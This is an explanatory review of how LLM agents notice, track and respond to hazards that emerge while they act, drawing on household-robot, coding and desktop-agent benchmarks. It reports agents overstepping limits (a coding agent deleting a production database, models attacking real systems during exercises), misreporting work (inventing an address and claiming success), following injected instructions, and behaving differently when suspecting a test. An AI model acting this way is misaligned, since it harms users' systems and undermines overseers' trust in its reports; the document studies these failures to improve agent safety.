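# How LLM agents discover hazards while acting and update their models of risk

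## What it means for a hazard to emerge through interaction

A large language model (LLM) is a system that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. An LLM agent is such a model connected to tools, so that some of what it writes can run a command on a server, send an email or move a robot arm. Much safety testing of language models still deals with single exchanges, in which a tester types a harmful request and records whether the model refuses. That method misses a large class of accidents with agents. Even when the user's request is harmless and the software has no faults, harm can result from something in the surroundings that nobody mentioned, or something the agent changed while working. An interaction hazard is a danger of this kind, which nobody could infer from the instruction and the code alone, and which is revealed or created only as the agent acts.

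### The agent loop and partial observability

*History Anchors* (2026), a study of how earlier actions steer later ones, describes an agent as working in a loop in which the model reads the history of its tool calls, decides which tool to call next, and adds the result to the history. The sequence of actions and observations in one run is its trajectory. Because every result stays in the history, the model rereads an early mistake before each later decision.

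Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, write the loop as two equations. Their agent controls a robot arm by writing and running programs:

aₜ = π(I, o₀…oₜ, c₀…cₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Here, I is the instruction, oₜ is the camera image at step t, and cₜ is the text that tools return, such as file contents, emails and web pages. The agent π uses these to produce the next program aₜ. The state sₜ is the complete condition of the world at step t, and T is the rule for how the program changes it. Only the second equation includes the state, so the outcome can depend on things that the agent's images and text don't show, such as what is behind the cabinet door.

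This gap is called partial observability. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) reason that because a household robot never has access to the true state, it must keep a belief state, bₜ ≈ p(sₜ | o₀…oₜ, a₀…aₜ₋₁). This is a probability distribution over the situations the robot might be in, given everything it has observed and done so far. In practice, a structured summary, such as a list of objects and their conditions, often replaces the distribution.

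Sun and Zhang count a trajectory as unsafe if the state enters a set of unsafe outcomes at any step, even if it later leaves that set. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, shows why intermediate steps matter. If a robot puts an apple on a stained plate and wipes the plate afterwards, the kitchen looks fine at the end, so checking only the final state would miss the hazard.

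### Where the danger can lie

In the simplest case, the instruction names the harm. For example, one of Sun and Zhang's tasks is to write a prohibited slogan on a whiteboard. A model can recognise the problem from the wording before it acts, and ordinary refusal tests cover this case well.

Hazards can also be in the code or in a tool's definition. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tests agents on risky third-party skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The user's request is benign, and the risk comes from the package. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, hides malicious instructions in build files, among other places. An agent may not open such a file until the middle of its task, but anyone who read the file closely beforehand would find the instructions, so this is not strictly an interaction hazard.

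Other dangers exist before the agent starts but become visible only when it looks. In *IS-Bench*, a robot told to put an apple on a plate opens the cabinet and finds that the plate is stained. Hu and colleagues give a software example, in which resetting a database is routine in development but catastrophic in production, and a README file, code comment or configuration setting shows which environment the agent is in. *AGrail* (2025) gives the example of renaming a file, which is harmless unless another file already has the new name, in which case the agent may overwrite it.

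Sometimes an agent's instructions are wrong about its environment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 on four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so attacks that would have been harmless in a simulation reached real targets. The tool outputs contained considerable evidence that the systems were real. One internal research model spent significant time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a full replica.

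The last case is danger that the agent creates. Cooking noodles requires turning on a stove, which somebody then has to turn off. Alexey Grigorev describes a more serious example in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). Grigorev managed an online course platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists what it controls in a "state file". In February 2026, Grigorev had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deploy a second website from a new computer that lacked the state file. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped the run, asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and pointed it to an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the whole course platform. The agent then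 ran `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly.

Before the unpacking, that command would have removed the duplicates, but when run afterwards it deleted the production database, the network around it and the automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards, and Grigorev accepts the blame. The agent had advised at the outset against running both sites from one Terraform setup, so it had a general reason for caution well before the specific hazard existed.

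Created hazards include sequences whose steps are harmless singly and harmful together. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, define the pattern formally: safe(aₜ | contextₜ) is true for every step t, and yet the trajectory as a whole violates a safety property. Their example is an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. Agents may read documents and may send emails, and the two in that order can leak the credentials. (Strictly, the pair is a leak only if the email carries them. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their own classifier works at the level of tools and cannot inspect what an email contains.)

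The word "context" is important in this definition because a checker that examines each step alone has no grounds to stop the email. A checker with a record that the agent has read credentials can stop the email when the agent proposes to send it. Tracking past steps therefore matters as much as inspecting the present one. *DreamGuard* (2026), a system that screens proposed actions, similarly distinguishes immediate risks from long-horizon ones, which build up over a trajectory.

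Security researchers use the similar term "interaction threats" in a different sense. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by source into endogenous ones (flaws inside the agent), exogenous ones (attacks from outside) and interaction threats, which arise from feedback loops between the agent and the outside world. Examples of interaction threats include failed tool calls and misinformation spreading between agents. An interaction hazard, as defined above, depends on what information reveals the danger and requires neither an attacker nor a malfunction.

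### A test for hazards that the agent has to see

Sun and Zhang offer a test for whether an agent can recognize a danger from its instruction or must also observe the scene. I is the instruction, K is the agent's knowledge of the world, and O is its observation of the scene. The function h equals 1 if its inputs are enough to conclude that carrying out I is unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

- A case is instruction-explicit if h(I, K) = 1.
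- A case is environment-grounded if h(I, K) = 0 and h(I, K, O) = 1.

In Sun and Zhang's example, a robot is told to turn on a switch. The switch powers a soldering iron, a hand tool that gets hot enough to melt metal, and the iron is resting on a wooden desk. I and K alone give no reason for alarm, since switching something on is safe in nearly every room, so h(I, K) = 0. The camera image adds the iron and the wood underneath it. Given the general knowledge that soldering irons heat up when they have power and that hot metal can set wood alight, h(I, K, O) = 1. If the iron were sitting in a metal stand, h(I, K, O) would be 0 and the same instruction would be safe. Sun and Zhang construct all their environment-grounded tasks this way, by setting a usually harmless instruction in one of the few scenes where it is dangerous.

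The class of a case depends on the agent's knowledge, K. Suppose the agent worked at this desk yesterday and its notes record that the switch feeds a soldering iron with no stand. Then h(I, K) = 1 before the camera takes a picture, and the task becomes instruction-explicit. With less knowledge, the case can belong to neither class, because if the agent doesn't know what a soldering iron does, h(I, K, O) = 0 even with the iron in full view.

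The test depends on what the agent's information would justify concluding, even if the agent fails to draw that conclusion. For example, in one of Sun and Zhang's trials on a physical robot arm, the agent rubbed a wet tissue over a bare memory module that was clearly visible in its camera view.

The test has no separate term for code. Sun and Zhang treat file contents as tool output, so in their notation an agent that reads a malicious script is making an observation. To single out interaction hazards, the test must include the code C alongside the instruction I, and the condition becomes h(I, C, K) = 0.

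The test by itself also doesn't cover hazards that the agent creates. O is an observation of the current scene, and h concerns the instruction as a whole. At the start of Grigorev's evening, no observation could have shown the old state file in place of the current one, because the agent had not yet unpacked it. A time-indexed version of the test would cover such hazards. At each step t, h would take all observations and actions up to t as input, and would be 1 if the next proposed action is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a hazard that the agent creates, h would start at 0 and change to 1 after one of the agent's actions.

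Judging "carrying out I" as a whole is also coarse, because the same instruction can often be carried out safely or unsafely. In one of Hu and colleagues' three scenarios, an agent with a legitimate task may reset an entire database when a targeted migration would do. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents at chosen points of a trajectory, expresses this distinction with two sets. At decision point i, Fᵢ is the set of actions that fulfil the request and Sᵢ is the set of actions that avoid the risk. If the sets don't overlap, no safe path exists and the agent should intervene instead of proceeding. If they do, it should find an action that belongs to both. In the framework's running example, the agent retrieves a list of devices before switching any off and finds that it includes a refrigerator and a security camera, which it should leave on.

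### Situational and temporal risks

Knowing that a hazard exists still leaves open when the agent has to deal with it. Sima and colleagues divide hazards along that line.

A situational risk is a state that is dangerous only in combination with an intended action. A dusty plate in a cupboard is harmless until the robot is about to put an apple on it. A fragile object on a countertop becomes a problem when the robot plans to wipe the surface. Formally, a situational rule r takes the belief state bₜ and the intended action ãₜ as inputs, and the agent faces a situational risk if r(bₜ, ãₜ) = 1 for at least one rule. The remedy has to come before the action. Sima and colleagues would have the robot wipe the plate and then continue, whereas simply blocking the action would leave the robot holding the apple.

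A temporal risk is a state that must be corrected before the task ends. A temporal rule u takes only the belief state bₜ as input, and the risk exists as long as u(bₜ) = 1 for at least one rule. The agent creates some temporal risks itself, such as a running tap or a lit stove. Others were already there, such as a rag on the floor that someone may slip on. The agent has some freedom over when to correct the risk, but acting too early can spoil the task. For example, a robot can't fill a cup if it turns off the tap as soon as u(bₜ) = 1.

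Lu and colleagues use a similar division in *IS-Bench*. Of the 388 risks in its 161 scenarios, 24.2% require a check before a risky step and 75.8% require one after. Sima and colleagues treat these as broadly matching situational and temporal risks, respectively. The proportions are weak evidence about real homes because GPT-4o drew up the safety principles from an existing set of household tasks, people filtered them, and the team then added objects to create hazards that the tasks lacked.

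The distinction between situational and temporal risks also applies to software. Resetting a database is a situational risk because the danger comes from running that command on a production server. Hu and colleagues mention agents that get past a permission error by opening files to every user. If the agent means to restore the permissions later, it has taken on a temporal risk. An email can't be unsent, so a system has to catch a leak by email as a situational risk, before the agent sends the message.

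### What a risk model contains and how it changes

A risk model is whatever the agent, or a component attached to it, uses to judge danger. It may be a separate program with explicit tables, or it may exist only in the LLM's training and the text of its prompt. A full one would have these parts, though many systems have only some of them:

- a tracked state, meaning what the model takes the present situation to be (the burner is on, the state file lists the production database);
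- rules that mark certain states, or pairs of state and action, as hazardous;
- a probability of harm, given the tracked state and the evidence so far;
- a forecast of where the next steps are likely to lead;
- checks before each action, which turn the other parts into a decision to proceed, repair something first, ask or stop.

New information can change such a model in two ways. A state update changes the tracked state but leaves the rules and probabilities fixed. For example, when the robot opens the cabinet and sees the stains, it changes its entry for the plate to "stained", and its existing rule against putting food on stained surfaces now applies. A model revision changes the rules or probabilities themselves. For example, a robot with no rule about plates might serve food on a stained one, receive a complaint, and add the rule, which then applies in every later kitchen.

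Avoiding Grigorev's accident required only a state update. `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists, which is basic knowledge about the tool, but the agent failed to account for a change in that list. Anthropic's internal research model eventually made the corresponding update when it correctly inferred that its surroundings were real, and it immediately stopped the attack. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the runs, so the stop may have been luck.

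The difference between the two kinds of change can be small. If a README file identifies a server as production, an agent that already has a rule about production servers updates its state. If the file contains a prohibition that the agent could not have derived, such as a ban on restarting a certain service on Fridays, the agent adds a rule, and the revision happens in the middle of a run. Most revisions, however, draw on earlier runs, because a single trajectory seldom contains enough evidence to justify a new rule.

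Updating a state record cannot help an agent detect a hazard that the record has no way to express. Sima and colleagues describe every scene in a fixed vocabulary of eight conditions (cooked, dusty, frozen, hot, open, stained, switched on, wet), three spatial relations (inside, on top of, next to) and a set of labels such as "flammable". Sun and Zhang mention the hazard of an induction cooker with an empty pot on it. "Empty" is not among the eight conditions, and the record holds only positive facts, so a pot that the robot has seen to be empty gets the same entry as a pot it has never looked into. A rule that uses this record must therefore flag both pots or neither. Looking again will not help, because the robot records each new observation in the same vocabulary.

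A model may also have the vocabulary to describe a hazard but no rule that identifies it. The vocabulary includes "wet" and "switched on", but without a rule that combines them, a model could track a damp cloth and a live power strip perfectly and raise no alarm. Sima and colleagues derived 20 rules from 20 general safety principles, 14 situational and 6 temporal, and report that these cover approximately 80% of the risks in *IS-Bench*, which leaves nearly 80 risks without a rule. They note that the vocabulary can grow as new rules require. Adding to it revises the model.

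An LLM that keeps its notes in ordinary prose avoids the narrowest form of this problem, because it can write "the pot is empty" whether or not a designer foresaw it. It is then limited by K, what it knows about empty pots on induction cookers. With either kind of model, an observation that fits none of the expected situations, such as smoke from a pot whose entry lists no problem, can show that something is missing, but not which condition or rule to add.

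## How well agents notice hazards that appear while they act

A test for interaction hazards has to let the agent act. Researchers published several such tests in 2025 and 2026, covering household robots, coding agents, and agents that order food or operate a desktop computer. The agents often finished the task but left a hazard in place. It is harder to tell from the scores whether an agent missed a hazard or noticed it and continued.

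### Checking for hazards in the middle of a task

All 161 instructions in *IS-Bench*, the source of the stained plate example, are neutral requests such as "cook noodles". Lu and colleagues started from 30 safety principles, such as turning a burner off after use and keeping flammable things away from it. For each of the 388 risks in the tasks, they had GPT-4o write a condition that a program can check in the simulator and identify the risky step it applies to. For example, "the plate has no stains" must be true before the robot puts the apple on it, and "the stove is off" must become true at some point after the robot turns the stove on.

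At each step the agent receives pictures from five virtual cameras, a list of objects it can handle and a record of its past actions. It then picks one of 18 skills, such as opening, wiping or switching on. Human annotators ran a reference plan for each task to confirm that a robot could deal with every hazard and finish the task, so low scores cannot be due to impossible tasks.

The benchmark has four main scores, given here under the names that Sima and colleagues use:

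- Task success is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal, whatever happens on the way.
- Safe Success is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal and meets every safety condition that came into force.
- Pre is the share of conditions due before a risky step that the agent met.
- Post is the share of conditions due after a risky step that the agent met.

Suppose a robot cooks noodles with a bottle of oil standing on the stove, then turns the burner off. It gets credit for task success and for the Post condition. It fails the Pre condition because it should have moved the oil before cooking, and that one failure means it also fails Safe Success.

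Pre and Post mean little without the task success rate. They count only the conditions that took effect, so an agent that does very little can score well. In one of Lu and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 100% on Pre while finishing 1.8% of its tasks, presumably because it seldom reached a risky step.

### What household agents scored

Sima and colleagues ran five models on *IS-Bench* and published the results in July 2026. They ran each model once with a plain prompt, which already called for "safe and effective task plans", and once with a prompt that added general safety tips and had the model write down a preventive measure before each action. All figures are percentages.

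| Model | Prompt | Task success | Safe Success | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | plain | 77.7 | 35.3 | 15.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | safety reasoning | 71.7 | 31.2 | 29.5 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | plain | 78.0 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | safety reasoning | 74.7 | 45.3 | 39.3 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | plain | 88.0 | 25.8 | 21.3 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | safety reasoning | 82.0 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 81.3 |
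| Qwen3-VL-32B | plain | 70.5 | 25.2 | 16.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | safety reasoning | 71.2 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | plain | 69.3 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | safety reasoning | 57.6 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 61.1 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 finished 78.0% of the tasks but only 28.0% safely. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 88.0% but only 25.8% safely, so in 62% of all tasks it did what the user wanted but broke at least one safety condition.

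Agents are worst at meeting the safety conditions that apply before a risky step. With the plain prompt, no model met more than about a fifth of these conditions, while most met well over half of those due afterwards. Lu and colleagues suggest that the later conditions are easier because an agent can infer them from its own action history. If it has turned on a stove, for example, it can infer that it should turn the stove off. A stain on a plate doesn't appear in that history, so the agent has to find it in the picture and connect it with what it is about to do.

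Safety reasoning roughly doubled the Pre scores. It raised Safe Success to 45.3% for GPT-5.2 and 46.0% for Gemini, while task success fell by 3.3 and 6.0 points. Chance alone can move a score by five to eight points on a benchmark of this size, so the safety gains are solid, but neither loss in task success is conclusive on its own. Results published by Lu and colleagues in June 2025 make the losses more believable, because a similar prompt lowered task success by an average of 9.4 points across their models, and GPT-4o dropped from 81.3% to 53.8%. The prompt does not always help, since GPT-4o's Safe Success fell slightly in the 2026 runs.

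There is little sign of progress between model generations. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a higher Safe Success than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 42.5% in the 2025 runs, but its prompt included a general reminder to consider hazards, which may explain part of its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sima and colleagues raised the scores much further by giving agents a structured memory of the scene, so the same models can do better than their low baselines.

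### Seeing a stain and foreseeing the problem

Lu and colleagues put the safety conditions in the prompt to find out where agents go wrong. GPT-4o then met 91.2% of the conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 92.2%. The researchers conclude that the models can carry out the precautions and that their main difficulty is perceiving and recognising the risk.

That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. From a prompt that lists the hazards, the agent learns where they are and also that somebody cares about them. An agent that had already seen the stain but thought it was not its responsibility would improve just as much.

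Lu and colleagues also had agents describe the dangers of a task before starting it. In the safety-reasoning condition, GPT-4o named 53.3% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro named 65.7%. Drawing boxes around the visible objects in the images raised this awareness score by 13.5 points on average, which suggests that poor visual perception is part of the problem. But the agent answers after seeing only the opening scene, so it can't see a stain inside a closed cabinet and can at best guess that a plate might be dirty. The awareness score therefore measures general foresight, and is weak evidence of whether the agent would notice the stain once the door is open.

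Sima and colleagues studied the same question by having Qwen3-VL-8B work from explicit descriptions of the scene. When the model had to describe the objects and their positions before each decision, its Pre score stayed at 17.2%. When it instead received a structured record of the scene, kept up to date by a larger model, Pre rose only to 19.2%, although Post rose from 46.2% to 57.5%. Even when the record listed the plate as stained, the agent usually put the food on it. They attribute this to a lack of counterfactual reasoning, meaning that the agent does not work out whether its next action would make a harmless state dangerous. The experiment used one small model, and a larger one might make better use of the same record.

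### A robot arm under a coding agent

In November 2026 Sun and Zhang published results for three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, on a harder version of the problem. Each model controlled a simulated robot arm through the coding agent Codex. The 36 tasks fall into three groups. In the "robustness" group, the user means no harm and doesn't realise that the request is dangerous in this scene. In the other two, the user asks for something harmful or an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email.

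Terra ended 82.4% of the robustness tasks in an unsafe state, and Sol ended 100% of them in one. Astra's rate was 70.6% at low reasoning effort, 76.5% at medium and 94.1% at high. Sun and Zhang attribute the rise to an agent being more likely to complete the harmful action when it handles the arm better. The percentages are consistent with 17 tasks run once each, so the gap between low and high effort would be four tasks, which is too few to establish a trend.

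No agent in any group declined a task or asked for confirmation first. When a run ended without harm, the annotators classified it as a failed attempt, for instance because the arm fumbled the object. Astra's 70.6%, the safest-looking figure in the set, therefore reflects some failed attempts and no caution that the annotators could detect.

Sun and Zhang included both instruction-explicit and environment-grounded tasks, but they report one rate per group, not separate rates for the two kinds, so their data can't show how much harder a danger is to recognise when it has to be seen. The malicious requests offer a partial comparison. Many of those dangers are in the wording, as with the prohibited slogan, and the agents still produced harm in 50% to 100% of the malicious tasks. If an agent writes a slogan that it should refuse on reading the instruction, then better visual perception might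 not have prevented the harm in the power strip task either.

Five further trials on a physical arm, one per task, confirmed that the failures don't depend on the simulator. One was the trial with the wet tissue and the memory module. Another used a cup of water and the same kind of module. Sun and Zhang's text says the request was to carry the cup along a path that crosses the module, but a caption gives the instruction as pouring the liquid "onto the green circuit board". If the caption is right, the harm is explicit in the request, and the trial isn't environment-grounded by their own definition.

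### Risks from the surroundings and risks from the user

Unlike stains and wet cloths, hazards on a screen are often put there deliberately. In *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 control of a virtual desktop computer and set them 492 risky tasks. In 254 tasks, the risk came from the environment: phishing sites, phishing emails, pop-ups, forged login forms, misleading text, and the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. In the other 238, it came from the user's request.

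For each run, Yang and colleagues used fixed rules to determine whether the agent completed the risky act, such as reaching a phishing site. They had GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judge whether it had intended the act. For environmental risks, the average rates were 89.1% for intention and 60.3% for completion. For user risks, they were 81.3% and 59.1%.

The rates of intended and completed risky acts differ partly because many agents tried to do something risky and failed. Agents also caused harm without intending to. They usually tried to close a pop-up by clicking the "X", but often missed and hit the advertisement. In the pop-up tasks, Llama 3.2 90B completed the risky act in 72.0% of runs, while GPT-4o found the intention to do so in only 66.3%. On phishing sites, agents typically kept working even though the browser displayed a "Not secure" label.

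These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary use of agents leads to harm. Yang and colleagues favoured tasks that often triggered a risk in repeated trial runs. They also made some risks easier to trigger because the agents of the time were weak. The division by source is imprecise too. The "user" group includes requests to post misinformation and requests to upload a project to a public code repository when its files contain passwords or access keys. The upload request itself is harmless and the danger is in files that the agent could inspect, so it belongs with the interaction hazards.

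*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with seven agents that order food, book travel and arrange services in shops. Each of its 750 tasks included an attack in one of five places: the user's instructions, the environment, the agent's memory, the results of its tools, or its system prompt. In one case, the agent knew about a customer's allergy but ordered food containing the allergen after an attacker altered the product information.

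In food delivery, attacks through the user's instructions succeeded in 20.3% of tasks on average, and attacks through the environment in 11.1%. *RiOSWorld* reported a slightly higher rate for the environment. The two studies used different attacks, models and ways of selecting tasks, so neither result is strong evidence about which source is more dangerous in general.

A system-prompt reminder listing the safety rules relevant to the task cut these rates to 4.6% and 4.4%. Agents in *IS-Bench* likewise coped with hazards once somebody had listed them. But attacks that used false information from the agent's own tools still succeeded in 45.3% of tasks after the reminder. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents treat tool results as authoritative and seldom question them. An agent that accepts whatever its tools return will not discover hazards caused by false results.

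Extra reasoning had mixed effects on attacks delivered through the environment. Turning on thinking mode lowered the attack success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 by 2 and 6 percentage points in two of the three domains, but raised it by 18 points against Qwen-Plus in food delivery. Longer reasoning can lead an agent to question what it sees or to find reasons to go along with the attack.

Such failures can also happen without an attacker. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested how three agents handle data in scenarios modelled on real deployments (Singapore AISI, 2026). No agent was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents that completed a task often looked up information they did not need or sent information to someone who should not have had it. As with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the kitchen, task completion was a poor indicator of safety.

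### Errors that build up over a long run

An agent's own mistake may create a hazard that causes no visible trouble for many steps. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find such mistakes in the record of a run. Its 596 trajectories average 24 steps and involve benign requests, valid tools and no attacks. In 430 of them, the agent makes at least one error with potentially serious consequences.

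Wang and colleagues sort the errors into five kinds. The agent may exceed what the user authorised, rely on a tool or permission it doesn't have, assert something without evidence, skip a necessary check, or lose track of what has already happened. In one trajectory, a tool fails to return a hotel's address, and the agent makes one up and tells the user that it has retrieved all the addresses.

The models here acted as auditors, reading a record that another agent had produced. Wang and colleagues scored them with F1, a figure from 0 to 100 that is high only if an auditor catches most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. In April 2026 and later revisions, they reported these results for the synthetic trajectories:

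- On whether a whole trajectory was safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best among the models in the main comparison, with an average F1 of 80.3. Trained human evaluators scored 91.0.
- On finding the risky step, to within three steps, and naming its exact type from a list of twelve, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 36.7. The humans scored 73.2.

A separate trial tested something closer to noticing a hazard in time. Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe trajectory off just after its first risky action and mixed these fragments with an equal number of safe ones. GPT-5.5 did best, with an F1 of 64.4, and classified 66% of the fragments correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Most models leaned towards calling a fragment safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 80.3 on full trajectories to 64.4 on fragments. This suggests that auditors rely heavily on what comes after the mistake, which isn't available to a component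 meant to stop the next step. The size of the fall is only a rough guide, because the two sets have different mixes of safe and unsafe cases.

Auditing is easier than acting in one respect, because an auditor only has to look for errors. The trajectories may also be easier to judge than real runs. A model produced most of the unsafe ones by inserting one to three errors into a safe trajectory, and Wang and colleagues kept only those that all three annotators accepted, which removed many doubtful cases.

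One mistake can also make the next more likely. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, models this as a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the world from one state to another with some probability. It hypothesises that over a long interaction an agent's actions can bring the system into a risky state, where the agent becomes more likely to choose risky actions. This amplification occurred in an experiment modelled on traffic monitoring.

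A hypothetical example shows why this matters for testing. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of taking a risky action at each step until it takes one, and a 20% chance at each step after that. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one risky action is 33%, the same as without amplification, but the expected number of risky actions rises from 0.4 to about 1.0. A test that only labels each run safe or unsafe would miss this difference, as would one that starts every run from a clean state and stops at the first violation.

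One traffic-monitoring setup is weak evidence of how common the effect is, and more than one mechanism could explain the result. A risky state may offer more ways to do harm, or the agent may follow the pattern of its earlier behaviour, which is still in its history. Repairing the state would address the first mechanism, but the second calls for changing what the agent reads about its own past.

### Simulated surroundings and automatic judges

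Nearly all of these scores come from simulations, which leave out parts of the real world. In *IS-Bench*, only the robot changes its surroundings, so it never has to notice, for example, that a child has come into the kitchen while the stove is on. Lu and colleagues point out that people in real homes bring new dangers and get in the way.

Software tests have a related weakness when a language model simulates the tools. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) argues that these simulations are too simple and static, so safety scores can differ substantially from behaviour in real systems. In the joint exercise by Singapore AISI and its Korean partner, the model simulating the user sometimes took on the agent's role, and some agents behaved as though they knew they were in a simulation. An agent that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than usual, or may take risks because it believes nothing is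 real.

Fixed hazard lists limit what a test can find. *IS-Bench* uses a program to check for 388 listed risks, so a robot that avoids them all but creates an unlisted danger still gets a perfect safety score. This is a weakness in a benchmark about emerging hazards, because unforeseen hazards are the ones an agent most needs to notice for itself. Human reviewers could catch some of them by examining the whole run, but this would cost much more.

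The reliability of the judging varies between tests. *IS-Bench* computes its four main scores from the simulator's state, which leaves little room for interpretation. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge, had two people check each verdict, and corrected fewer than 5% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with GPT-4.1 in 3.4% of cases. The intention scores in *RiOSWorld* are less reliable, because GPT-4o had to infer the agent's purpose from what it wrote and did.

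### Missing a hazard and carrying on regardless

An agent that puts an apple on a stained plate gets the same score whether it overlooked the stain or noticed it and ignored it. Better cameras or a better record of the scene would help an agent that overlooked the stain, but one that ignored it needs different priorities or a separate component that can stop it.

Sun and Zhang's annotators worked from videos of the arm and the final state of the scene. The study's definition of a failed attempt includes the agent not recognising the risk, but a video can't establish whether the agent recognised it. The agent's written reasoning would be better evidence, though still imperfect, because a model can notice a risk without writing it down. In Anthropic's security exercises, the models had the evidence but discounted it.

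The *IS-Bench* prompt lets the agent attach a written caution to each action. These cautions could help show whether an agent noticed a hazard, though the benchmark's four scores use only the actions. For example, an agent that wrote "the plate is dirty" and then put the apple on it would clearly have noticed the hazard and carried on anyway.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the two explanations more directly, for agents working under an operator's rules, by varying three factors independently. These are goal pressure (such as an imminent software release or a nearly full disk), how much of the operator's rules has dropped out of the agent's working context, and whether the agent has an opportunity to do something unsafe. The rules themselves stay the same throughout, and pressure never gives the agent extra permissions.

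If agents in such an experiment break a rule mainly when it has dropped out of their context, ignorance is the likely cause. If they break it while it is still in their context, and do so more often under pressure, they are putting the goal ahead of safety. A tester could apply the same design to the kitchen robot by separately varying whether the stain is visible and whether the user is in a hurry, to see which makes the robot skip the wiping.

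## Keeping track of the hazardous parts of the situation

An agent can also notice a hazard and later lose track of it. Suppose a kitchen robot turns on a tap, then turns away to fetch a pan and can no longer see the tap. To know whether the tap is still running, the model has to find the command that turned it on in the list of past actions and check that no later command turned it off. It has to do the same for every burner and door, before every action. Hazards that the robot has seen but not acted on are even harder to track. In *IS-Bench*, the agent receives its past actions but not its past images, so a stain it saw three steps ago may not appear anywhere in its input.

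Software agents usually keep what they have read in a transcript, but the transcript can grow longer than the model can process at once. One participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of teams that build software-engineering agents, described a run in which an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which overflowed their contexts, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

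An alternative is to keep a short, separate record of the conditions that matter for safety and update it as the agent works. Researchers have built such records for household robots and software agents.

### A graph of the scene

Sima and colleagues call their version for household robots Just-In-Time Memory. Its tracked state is a graph:

Gₜ = (Vₜ, Eₜ, σₜ, τ)

Vₜ is the robot's set of known objects at step t, and Eₜ records their relative positions, for example that a peach is inside the fridge. σₜ lists the current condition of each object, such as "stained" or "switched on". τ gives each object permanent tags for its function or its relevance to safety. A stove is tagged "heat source". A rag and a sponge are both tagged "cleaning tool", so the system can treat them alike.

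At each step, the model that plans the robot's behaviour outputs two actions, one to carry out now and one planned for the next step. After the robot carries out the first, a second model, Qwen3-VL-32B, uses the new camera images to write a patch, a short list of changes to the graph. For example, when the robot takes a plate from a cabinet and sets it on the counter, the patch removes the entry "plate inside cabinet", adds "plate on top of counter" and marks the plate as dusty.

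The second model receives only the part of the graph around the objects named in the two actions. It is instructed to keep an earlier entry whenever it can't see clearly whether something has changed. A tap recorded as "switched on" therefore keeps that entry after it goes out of view.

Under this policy, if someone else turned the tap off, the entry would be wrong until the robot looked again. *IS-Bench* can't reveal this problem because only the robot changes anything in the benchmark.

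### Rules that wait for an intended action

The graph holds no judgement about danger. That comes from 20 rules, each with four parts:

r = ⟨mode, φ, ψ, V⟩

Each rule's mode is situational or temporal. φ is a hazardous pattern in the graph. Only situational rules need ψ, the intended action that would make the pattern dangerous. V is the condition that must hold before the hazard counts as resolved. GPT-4o translated general safety principles into this form, and people then spent about an hour checking the results.

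In the rule about dirty plates, φ is a dusty or stained container or surface, and ψ is a plan to put food on or in it. The rule applies only when both are present, and V then requires the container or surface to be free of dust and stains before the robot carries out the plan. Because the rule refers to tags, it works for any food and any container or surface that the graph can describe.

When a rule matches, the system adds a skill and one example of an earlier success to the planning model's prompt. A skill is a text of at most 200 words that explains how to remove the hazard, which objects to use and when to act. The planning model then chooses the robot's next action.

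Unlike a guardrail, this system never blocks an action, so the planning model can act against its advice. The model can also propose one action and then take another. The system applies its situational rules only to the proposed action, so it would not check a dangerous last-minute change.

### A peach, a dirty plate and an open fridge

In one of Sima and colleagues' examples, a robot has to take a peach out of the fridge and put it on a plate. The plate is dirty, and there is a rag on the counter. The whole cycle then works as follows:

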